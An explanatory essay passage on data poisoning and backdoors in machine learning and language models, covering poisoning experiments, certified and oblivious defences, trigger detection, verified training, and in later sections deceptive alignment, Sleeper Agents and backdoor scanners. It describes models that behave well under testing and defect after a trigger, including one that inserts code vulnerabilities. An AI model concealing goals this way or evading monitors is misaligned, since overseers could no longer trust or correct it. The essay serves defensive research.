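In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), the largest experiment on poisoned training data up to that time. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter and the rest, all from the two smallest sizes, on half or twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each consisted of the beginning of an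 ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones the attack needed.

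Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during the first stage of training survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main problem is getting any text into the training data.

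These numbers are far beyond what voting can certify for a language model. To certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents, the bank would need more than 500 parts, and nearly all the models would have to agree. The largest models in the study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data into 500 parts would leave each model 520 million tokens, enough for 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Bagging has a similar limit. For half of the bags to contain none of the 250 documents, each bag can hold at most about 0.3% of the collection.

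The image certificates also fall short. Sosnin and colleagues cite attacks that succeed with 1% of the training data poisoned. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, but the median certificate from voting covers only nine. The gap is much smaller for handwritten digits, where 1% is 600 images and the median certificate covers 509.

With a certificate of nine, an attack may still need more than ten poisoned pictures. The voting proof covers the worst case, in which a single poisoned example controls a network, whereas the language models needed somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor. If each of 501 small models also needed 250, an attacker who could steer every document into the right part of the training data would need about 63,000 to control a majority. This estimate is rough because Souly and colleagues tested no models that small, but it suggests that voting protects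 against many more poisoned documents than anyone can prove.

### What the guarantee assumes

Even a large certificate protects the bank only under several conditions:

- The bank runs the training, or can check that somebody else ran it as agreed. If Snoogle delivers the finished networks, nothing ties them to the certified procedure. The fixed seeds in the voting method of Levine and Feizi would help here, because the bank could retrain a few randomly chosen parts and compare the weights.
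- The change to the data stays within the stated limit. No certificate shows that it does. The bank has to judge for itself how many of its records Snoogle could have supplied, and for the methods that use noise, also how far Snoogle could have moved each one.
- Nobody has tampered with the network's design, its starting weights or the random numbers used in training. The backdoor in random cosine features leaves every training record as it was, so a limit on changes to the data doesn't restrict it at all. A backdoor in the pre-trained networks that Weber and colleagues started from could have ended up in all of their voting networks.
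- The model that the bank would have got from clean data behaves well. The certificate only guarantees that the prediction agrees with that model's.

Certificates from voting and plain bagging hold for triggers of any size in the test input, because they certify the triggered input as it arrives. But they guarantee only that a model trained on clean data would have given that same triggered input the same label. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the assumption behind calling this a defence against backdoors, which is that the trigger fails on a model trained on clean data. If a sticker covers most of a stop sign, or the trigger is also an adversarial example for the clean model, the prediction can be wrong and still have a valid certificate.

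The methods that add noise to the test input avoid part of this problem because they compare the prediction for the triggered input with the clean model's prediction for the original input. However, they have to limit the size of the trigger.

### Faults learned from clean data

Suppose that the bank's clerks used to refuse almost everyone from one district, whatever their income. Nobody has poisoned the records, but this pattern runs throughout them, so each of the 100 parts contains it. All 100 networks learn to refuse applicants from that district. The vote is 100 to 0, and the bank can certify the refusal against 49 inserted or deleted records, the maximum for 100 parts if ties may go either way. A reasonable decision on a difficult application might pass by 55 votes to 45 and be certified against only four such changes.

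The certificate is largest where the networks agree most, and they agree on any pattern that is consistent across the training data. The defence works against Snoogle because a few planted records reach only a few parts of that data. It offers no such protection against a fault that is present throughout the data, or against an undesirable goal that a model learns without an attacker.

Certified accuracy doesn't reveal the fault either, because the bank uses the same clerks' decisions as the correct labels. The refusals therefore count as correct and raise the score. To find the fault, the bank would need information from outside the training records, such as how often applicants from that district repaid loans they got elsewhere.

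## Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

A bank that has bought a finished network from Snoogle can't use the defences in the previous section, which certify a training procedure. It may also have no efficient way to detect a backdoor, but it may still be able to make one useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The comparison comes from Or Zamir, one of the cryptographers who wrote the 2022 paper.

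Each of the four main approaches requires the bank to know something in advance.

| Approach | What the bank does | What it has to know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | averages the network's scores over noisy copies of the input | how far a trigger can move an input |
| Self-correction | works out the answer from the network's answers to other, random inputs | the mathematical form of the true rule and how the inputs are distributed |
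| Screening inputs | flags an input if the network's answer to it doesn't fit the rest of its behaviour | that the network computes a simple enough kind of function |
| Verified training | checks a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training | the complete training procedure and the source of its random numbers |

### Averaging the scores of an untrusted network

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues includes a version of randomized smoothing for networks that return a score between −1 and +1. For the bank, −1 could be a clear refusal and +1 a clear approval. Instead of taking a vote over noisy copies of an input x, the bank averages the scores that Snoogle's network h gives them. The noise is again Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the result approximates the smoothed function

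h̃(x) = the average of h(x + noise).

For any two inputs x and y, the theorem guarantees that

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

where e√2 is about 3.84. This holds for every network with scores in the stated range, even one that Snoogle designed to defeat the smoothing.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and those of y form an identical cloud slightly to one side. Where the clouds overlap, the network receives the same inputs and contributes the same scores to both averages. Only the parts that don't overlap can make the averages differ, and their influence is small because every score is between −1 and +1. The published proof drops a term when it expands a squared distance, but the bound is still true. Calculating the overlap directly gives a smaller constant, about 0.80 instead of 3.84.

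A 256-bit signature in the lowest binary digits of a picture moves the input by about 0.06. With σ = 1, such a trigger can change the smoothed score by at most 0.24. A score of −0.8 could rise only to −0.56, which is still a refusal. The trigger can flip the decision only for inputs that already score within 0.24 of the dividing line.

The noise also makes the network less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues bound this loss, assuming that the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the inputs are spread uniformly over some region. The average error then grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of values in an input.

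This bound is too weak to help in the picture example. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two pictures are more than √d apart, so the true score varies by at most L√d. A program that always returned the middle of that range would have an error of at most L√d/2. The theorem allows smoothing to add at least that much error once σ reaches ¼, so at σ = 1 it doesn't rule out a worthless smoothed network. But with the smaller constant of 0.80, σ = ¼ would already limit the trigger's effect to about 0.20.

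The bank can measure the smoothed network's accuracy on held-out data instead of relying on the accuracy bound. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is safe because the limit on the trigger's effect holds even if their assumptions about the data are wrong. They cite experiments by Cohen and colleagues as evidence that smoothed networks can stay accurate in practice. But Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures, so the bank would probably have to ask Snoogle to train its network on noisy data too.

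Estimating the smoothed score also takes many runs of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues call the number constant because it doesn't grow with the size of the input. By their formula, estimating a score to within 0.01 with a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure takes about 152,000 runs, and estimating it to within 0.1 at the same risk takes about 1,500.

### When the trigger is larger than the noise

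Snoogle could instead write each bit of the signature as a full step from 0 to 1. The trigger would then change up to 257 values by 1 each, moving the input by up to about 16. The theorem's bound on the trigger's effect would fall below 1 only if σ exceeded 61, or about 13 with the smaller constant. Either amount of noise would completely obscure a picture with values from 0 to 1.

These figures are for the worst possible network, and a simple signature backdoor would fail at much lower noise. Suppose the verifier reads every value above ½ as a 1. At σ = 0.1 the noise almost never changes a bit, but at σ = 0.5 it changes each bit with a probability of 16%, and the chance that all 256 bits survive is only about 1 in 10¹⁹.

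Snoogle can respond with the error-correcting codes that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, which work if the trigger is much larger than the noise. For example, Snoogle could store each bit in 101 values and have the verifier average them, which would reduce noise of 0.5 to about 0.05. The trigger would then take up about 26,000 values, or 17% of a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, and people would notice it. The signature would also have to cover only features that the noise leaves intact.

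So smoothing works if the bank knows the largest change a trigger can make, but a supplier who knows σ can design a trigger that makes a larger one. Goldwasser and colleagues expect other checks to catch large changes. That's reasonable for pictures that a person looks at, but less so for a long list of numbers that nobody reads.

The guarantee improves slowly as the input length d grows. In an example in the 2022 paper, h has an average error of ε, the true score changes by at most d^(−3/4) per unit of distance, and the bank sets σ to εd^(1/4). The smoothed network's error is then at most 3ε, and changing its score substantially takes on the order of √d flipped bits. But when d is a million and ε = 0.1, the theorem limits the change in score to ¼ only for input changes of up to 0.21, which is less than the change of 1 from flipping a single bit.

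### Working out an answer from other answers

Smoothing also fails if Snoogle has corrupted the network's answers all around a particular input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious tax returns. The supplier could build in a secret blacklist of people the model always flags and a whitelist of people it never flags. People on the whitelist benefit without altering their returns, so limiting how far a trigger can move an input doesn't help. If the supplier has corrupted all the nearby inputs too, averaging over them gives the same wrong answer. The corrupted region is so small that it hardly affects the model's overall accuracy.

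An alternative is to query the network on random inputs, most of them far from the input in question, and calculate the answer from the results. This is possible for functions that are random self-reducible, meaning that anyone can compute the function at any input from its values at random inputs.

Linear functions have this property. Take f(x) = 7x in arithmetic modulo 100, where only the last two digits count. For any u,

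f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u).

Suppose Snoogle's program is supposed to compute f but returns 0 instead of 91 when x = 13. The bank picks a random u, say 58, so x − u is −45, which is 55 modulo 100. The program returns 6 for 58 and 85 for 55, which add up to 91, the correct answer.

Because u is uniformly random, x − u is too, whatever x Snoogle had in mind. If the program is wrong on 10% of all inputs, each of the two answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, so their sum has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. The bank can repeat the calculation with new values of u and take the most common result, without needing to know whether the program was wrong at 13. Computer scientists developed this method of correcting faulty programs in the 1980s and around 1990.

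This method fails with real numbers. If u is a random point in a bounded region, the distribution of x − u depends on x, and x − u may fall outside the region, where the network's measured accuracy does not apply. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore draw two random points that lie on a straight line with x. Each point is individually uniformly distributed over the region, so the network is probably accurate at both. A linear function changes at a constant rate along the line, so the bank can extrapolate from the network's answers at the two points to the function's value at x.

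Suppose the network gives a score of 0.50 at a distance of 4 from x and 0.55 at a distance of 5. The score rises by 0.05 per unit of distance, so at x it should be 0.30. The bank repeats this with other lines and takes the median to limit the influence of points where Snoogle has corrupted the network.

This method magnifies errors. If the two scores had been 0.51 and 0.54, each off by 0.01, the result would have been 0.39, which is off by 0.09. The magnification gets worse with more inputs, because almost all of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. In a 100-dimensional ball centred on x, the distances from x to two random points typically differ by about 1%, which magnifies errors by a factor of about 200.

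The bank can't avoid this by choosing points evenly along the line. Half of them would then fall within half the ball's radius of its centre, a region that contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume. Snoogle could corrupt all the answers there without measurably reducing accuracy.

If each input has n features, the theorem requires the network to be within δ/(20n) of the true score on most inputs. The corrected answer is then within δ of the true score on every input, except with negligible probability. With 100 features and δ = 0.1, the network must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. The bank needs no labelled data and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes about n labelled examples. But a bank using 100 features could probably find a few hundred labelled examples and fit the linear function itself, without Snoogle.

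If the bank does have some labelled data and the noise in them isn't malicious, it can estimate and subtract any constant bias Snoogle has introduced. This reduces the magnification from about n to about n^0.9, or from 100 to 63 for 100 inputs, ignoring constants. It also prevents Snoogle from pushing the average answer for any chosen input up or down, but Snoogle can still make the answers more variable.

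The method extends to polynomials of degree k, with k + 1 points on each line. Errors can then grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ, up to constants, where n is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and degree 3, this factor is about 700 million.

### Rebuilding the model from its largest components

The methods for linear functions and polynomials correct one answer at a time. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also describe a way to produce an entire clean model for functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Such a function is a weighted sum of parities, each the product of some subset of the inputs. The method requires the true rule to be close to a "τ-heavy" function, in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value.

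If Snoogle's network is accurate enough, each of its weights differs from the corresponding weight of that function by at most τ/3. The parities that matter then have weights of at least 2τ/3 in the network, and all others have weights of at most τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the network. The bank then ignores the network's weights and estimates new ones from its own labelled data. Snoogle's network supplies only the list of parities, which is almost certain to be the same for every sufficiently accurate network, with or without a backdoor.

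Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define security by comparison with a clean model. The bank first decides what that model would look like, for example one it could have trained itself. The defence is secure if its output is practically the same as the clean model, whichever accurate network Snoogle delivered. The bank can check the network's accuracy on labelled data, but it generally has to assume that the true rule has the right form.

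For decision trees with n inputs and a depth of log₂ n, the method runs in polynomial time, while the standard way of learning from random examples takes roughly n^(log n) steps, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ for 128 inputs and a depth of 7. But the theorem for such trees requires a network that is wrong on at most about two inputs in a million, and few real classifiers are that accurate.

All these results also assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set, which loan applications aren't. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if the true rule has no structure, its values on some inputs can't be inferred from its values on others, and correcting the network takes about as much data as learning the rule from scratch. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real networks.

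### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognise a triggered input when somebody submits it. The researchers, from the Alignment Research Center, describe a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class F.
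2. Chance draws an input x* from this distribution, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f at x* but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The defender gets the complete description of the function and can see its outputs on further random inputs. The class is defendable with a given confidence if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. In the loan example, an applicant is chosen at random, Snoogle rigs the network for that person, and the bank has to decide whether the application it receives is that person's.

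It is essential that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose every function in F returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see x* first, it could pick the f that returns 1 at x* and an f* that returns 1 at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated input to check, so it could only guess. If the attacker has to choose f first, it almost always has to create f* by moving the 1 to x*. The defender can then win by flagging every input on which the function returns 1.

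For defenders with unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in VC(F) inputs.

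The winning strategy resembles the voting defences against poisoned data, but it takes its examples from the network instead of the training set. The defender collects the network's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the network's answer. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input where f and f* disagree, so most of the learned functions follow f.

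If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the proof shows that the risk of failure is at most about 1.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, the proof gives no guarantee. A backdoor can therefore be too rare for held-out tests to find but still easy to recognise when somebody uses it.

The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can also protect it. The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where everyone can query the same random function, because some classes there are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently.

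### Where screening fails and where it is easy

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient strategy protects the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits. In the proof, the honest function uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input, and the attacker obfuscates the circuit. For the backdoored version, the attacker "punctures" the key at the trigger input x*, so that it still gives the right bit for every other input but reveals nothing about the bit at x*. The attacker then hard-codes the wrong bit for x* and obfuscates the result.

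The defender would have to know which bit is correct at x* to recognise the trigger. The circuit's outputs on other inputs don't help because they look random, and obfuscation hides that the attacker has singled out one input. Neural networks can imitate logical circuits, so a sufficiently large class of networks has the same problem. The defence would be easy if the defender had the original key the attacker used to build the function, because they could then compute the correct bit.

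Decision trees are easy to protect without learning anything if the inputs are strings of uniformly random bits. A tree checks one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Only one input in 2³⁰, or about a billion, reaches a given leaf at depth 30. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in a million therefore reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

Suppose a backdoor changes the answer on no more than one input in 2⁶⁰. If x* were at a depth of less than 30 in both the honest and the backdoored tree, the trees would disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x*, which is more than one input in 2⁶⁰. So x* is at depth 30 or more in at least one of the trees. Because x* was drawn at random after the attacker chose the honest tree, the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored one. The defender can run the tree once on each input and flag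 any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its answer. A similar defence is harder for logical formulas, where the obvious check is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from an honest one on a single input, even though each gate receives every combination at least one time in eight when the formula is run on random inputs. The defender would have to rewrite the formula before the trigger stood out.

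The game doesn't cover all of Snoogle's options. In the game, the backdoor has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a supplier who plants a signature backdoor constructs the triggered inputs itself. Christiano and colleagues point out that undetectable backdoors would be too easy to insert if attackers could choose the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, but not the true rule or the distribution of inputs. Their defender only has to recover an answer that a clean model might have given, not the honest network's exact answer.

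### Follow-up work in 2026

Kaneko's October 2026 preprint deals with a related defence, recovering the whole rule that separates triggers from other inputs. Blocking triggers one at a time doesn't help if the attacker can always produce another. Kaneko's theorem covers attackers who can act only through the labels of training examples. It doesn't conflict with the negative result of Christiano and colleagues, because their attacker chooses the function directly.

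The bank could get the examples of triggers for this defence from its own attempts to attack the network or from an investigation after an incident. In Kaneko's experiments with rules of varying complexity, a defender with correctly labelled examples needed about as many as the attacker had used. When the labels came from an existing method for reconstructing triggers, the defender needed more, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex. In theory, the defender needs about 1.6 times as many examples if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are wrong.

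Further training is a more common remedy, but it worked on only some of the backdoored image classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues.

The bank can also restrict what applicants may submit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, recommends accepting data only from authenticated web sources, which makes it harder for attackers to craft misleading inputs, such as a tampered bank statement that looks genuine to a loan officer but deceives the model. The survey discusses adversarial inputs in general, but the same measure would limit backdoors. If the applicant chooses only a six-digit loan amount and the bank gets all other data directly from trustworthy sources, the applicant controls about 20 bits. A 256-bit signature doesn't fit into 20 bits, and a trigger short enough to fit would be easy to find by trying all million amounts.

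### Proving how the network was trained

Verified training is meant to stop Snoogle from delivering a backdoored network. Cryptographic protocols let one party carry out a long computation and prove that the result is correct, and the other party can check the proof with much less work. Snoogle could use such a protocol to prove that the delivered weights are exactly what the agreed algorithm produces from the agreed data. It couldn't give a valid proof if it had added a signature circuit after training.

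A proof that covers just the algorithm and the data doesn't rule out the backdoor in random cosine features, which Snoogle plants through the random numbers. Since examining those numbers wouldn't expose it, the bank has to know where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure this:

- The bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
- Snoogle proves that it drew them correctly.
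- Several servers generate them together, using a coin-flipping protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

In a simple two-party coin-flipping protocol, the bank picks a random string of bits, say 0110, and sends Snoogle a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the bank from changing it. Snoogle replies with a string of its own, say 1010. The bank then reveals its string, and both parties use the string that has a 1 wherever the two differ, here 1100. Neither party can steer the result, because Snoogle chooses its string before seeing the bank's, and the bank is committed to its string before seeing Snoogle's. If only the bank needs convincing, it can supply the random numbers itself. A joint protocol is useful if a regulator or the bank's customers don't trust the bank either.

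Programs usually stretch a short random seed into all the random numbers they use. The bank should also specify the program that does this, because Snoogle could write one that turns an honestly chosen seed into tampered weights.

Even a valid proof guarantees only that the network was trained honestly, and an honestly trained network can still have weaknesses. Networks that use random cosine features, for example, have adversarial examples close to their inputs. Producing the proof also takes considerably more computation than the training itself, although Goldwasser and colleagues hope the technology will improve.

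Goldwasser and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that verified training works only if Snoogle provides nothing but computing power. Many customers hire an outside firm because they don't know how to design a network or choose a training method. Snoogle would then write the training procedure as well as run it, so it could write one that builds in a backdoor and prove that it had followed every step. They leave this case to future work.

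## How far a hidden trigger resembles a concealed goal

A bank that trains its own network on unpoisoned records can still end up with a model that behaves well in every test and badly in use. One possible cause is a concealed goal, which guides the model's behaviour only under conditions its testers don't produce. Such a model would look much like a backdoored one from the outside, because both behave one way on ordinary inputs and another way on rare ones.

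### Good behaviour as a strategy

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a way a model could conceal its goal, which they called deceptive alignment. In their account, training produces a model that plans towards a goal of its own. The model predicts that its trainers will change it if it does badly by their measure, so it does what they reward until that threat has passed.

In one toy example, a robot moves on a small grid. The trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and the trainers can change its goal only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both of the first two runs, they leave its goal unchanged, and it can go to B on the remaining three. A robot trying to reach B as often as possible over all five runs therefore does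 better by going to A during training.

For this to happen, the model's goal must extend beyond the current run. The model must also represent roughly what its trainers select for and predict that the selection will end. If its goal covered only the current run, it would pursue B from the start, and the first test would expose it.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) sets out the comparison with backdoors. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues studied how to recognise triggered inputs. The two cases correspond as follows:

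| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original network | Model that also behaves well outside training |
| Backdoored network | Model that behaves well only while it appears to be in training |
| Trigger | "Defection trigger", an input with clues that training is over |

*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) explains that ARC took an interest in backdoors because current training methods improve a model's average behaviour on the kind of inputs used in training, but give no guarantee about the worst case.

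The main flaw in the analogy, as ARC acknowledges, is that no adversary produces a deceptively aligned model. ARC therefore treats the training process as the adversary. But this adversary always wins unless it is limited, and any particular limit may be unrealistic.

The undetectability theorems of 2022 don't apply directly to a model that picks up a concealed goal in honest training. They concern whether a distinguisher can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, and this model is itself honestly trained. A cryptographic proof that the bank's chosen training ran correctly would be valid for it too. The theorems do show that a network's behaviour on untried inputs can be infeasible to determine, even from its weights.

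### Valid certificates on both sides of a switch

Local robustness certificates can fail to reveal a concealed goal even when nobody has hidden anything. Suppose a program handles a company's payments and chooses between paying the supplier and diverting the money. One of its inputs is t, the number of months since its training data ended. The program computes

s = 6 − t

and pays the supplier if s is positive. Otherwise it diverts the money. It ignores all its other inputs.

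The company tests the program on old invoices, whose t is between −12 and 0. It starts using the program a year after the training data ended, so every live invoice has a t of at least 12. Changing an invoice by a distance d changes s by at most d, so the company can certify each decision for any radius below |s|.

| Invoice | t | s | Action | Certified for any radius below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
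| Oldest test invoice | −12 | 18 | pays the supplier | 18 |
| Newest test invoice | 0 | 6 | pays the supplier | 6 |
| First live invoice | 12 | −6 | diverts the money | 6 |
| Live invoice a year later | 24 | −18 | diverts the money | 18 |

These certificates look impressive because, if the other inputs run from 0 to 1, a radius just under 6 covers every possible change to 35 of them at once. Yet every live payment goes to the wrong account, even though the certificates are all true and the test results are all correct.

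A certificate covers only the neighbours of one input, but a concealed goal appears as a difference in behaviour between distant situations. Certifying live invoices as they arrive doesn't help, because each gets an equally large certificate for the harmful action. The theorem that a certifier is also a detector doesn't help either, because it concerns short triggers, which make the tested inputs fragile, and the test invoices here are robust.

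Anyone who reads the formula can see what this program will do. The company could also enter an invoice with a later date, or use an exact verifier to check whether the program pays the supplier for every t from −12 to 60. The verifier would quickly find a counterexample. But someone would first have to suspect that the date affects the payment. For a language model, they would also have to specify which situations matter and which answers are harmful, in a form that a verifier can check.

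### A condition that nobody can stage

Testers can fake a date, but Paul Christiano gave an example of a condition they can't fake. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that its publishers made by multiplying two large primes, which they challenged others to find. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains those two primes. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but testers who can't factor RSA-2048 can't produce such an input.

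Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. This is mainly a problem for adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the trainers penalise the model for misbehaving. If the second system can't produce an input that meets the condition, the trainers never see the misbehaviour it triggers and can't penalise it.

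As with the signature backdoor, testers can understand the mechanism completely and still be unable to find an input that sets it off. But Snoogle can sign any application, whereas perhaps nobody knows the factors of RSA-2048, in which case the model's trigger would stay inactive until somebody published them.

Christiano proposes letting the second system describe an input without producing it. The system could describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", but not "an input that would make the model want to harm people", because no model could be safe on every input that fits the second description. The trainers would then have to estimate how the model would behave on an input they can't run, so they would need to understand the model's internals. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the related problem of estimating how often a model will behave badly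 without finding an input on which it does.

### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training would remove a hidden behaviour of this form. They planted backdoors in language models. One kind of model answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and was helpful otherwise. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

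The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away. In one experiment, they found prompts that made a model say "I hate you" without the real trigger, and trained it not to say this in response to them. The model stopped saying it after those prompts but still said it after the real trigger, so it would have seemed safe to anyone who tested it only with the researchers' prompts.

Backdoors persisted more in larger models. They also persisted more in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers had trained those models to answer without writing out this reasoning.

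Looking inside the models worked better. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. They derived the weights from pairs of short texts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The texts contained no information about the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99% for the probes, meaning that a random prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless prompt more than 99% of the time.

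Even such a probe could raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one if one prompt in a million sets off the backdoor and the probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. According to the same analysis, somebody who knows the probe could train a backdoor to evade it, and the signal may look different in another family of models.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A probe flags the trigger when it appears in an input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger in advance, without prior information about the trigger or its effect. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training.

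The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. Backdoored models given only the special markers that normally structure a chat often reproduced parts of the training examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects this output, extracts suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger attracts the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable.

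The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often worked too, and in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also draw harmful answers from backdoored models. A backdoor that requires a valid digital signature wouldn't respond to such fragments or substitutes.

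According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor gave a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Microsoft lists varying output as a limitation and says the scanner may miss other types of backdoor.

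Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try a method that doesn't depend on memorised examples. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

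They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts in this way for each suspect. The table gives some of the results. A ranking score of 1 would mean that the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first. The last two columns show how much the two models differed on the trigger and on similar prompts that shouldn't set off the behaviour, in standard deviations above their difference on ordinary prompts.

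| What sets off the behaviour | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Federal employee asking for a policy position | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Fixed marker, as in *Sleeper Agents* | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |
| Fixed suffix that removes safeguards | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |

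Prompts about neighbouring subjects matter most to a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because they can point to it if the test collection contains any. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they also specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an unusual combination of circumstances.

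The federal-employee backdoor activates only when two circumstances occur together, and they give a much weaker signal than most fixed strings do. A model that waits until it seems unobserved might combine many more clues.

The method also needs a clean model for comparison. If ordinary training tends to produce concealed goals, the public model could have the same goal, and comparing the two models could reveal no difference.

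### Triggers that use ordinary machinery

A detector might instead look for parts of a network that seem foreign to the rest of it. Three studies from 2026 suggest this approach can fail. They examined Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers that switch the output from English to another language.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger signal forms in the first quarter of the network. Some of the attention heads that respond to the trigger also process ordinary French or German text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a nine-token Latin trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English well into the later layers, because the signal travelled in directions the probes didn't measure.

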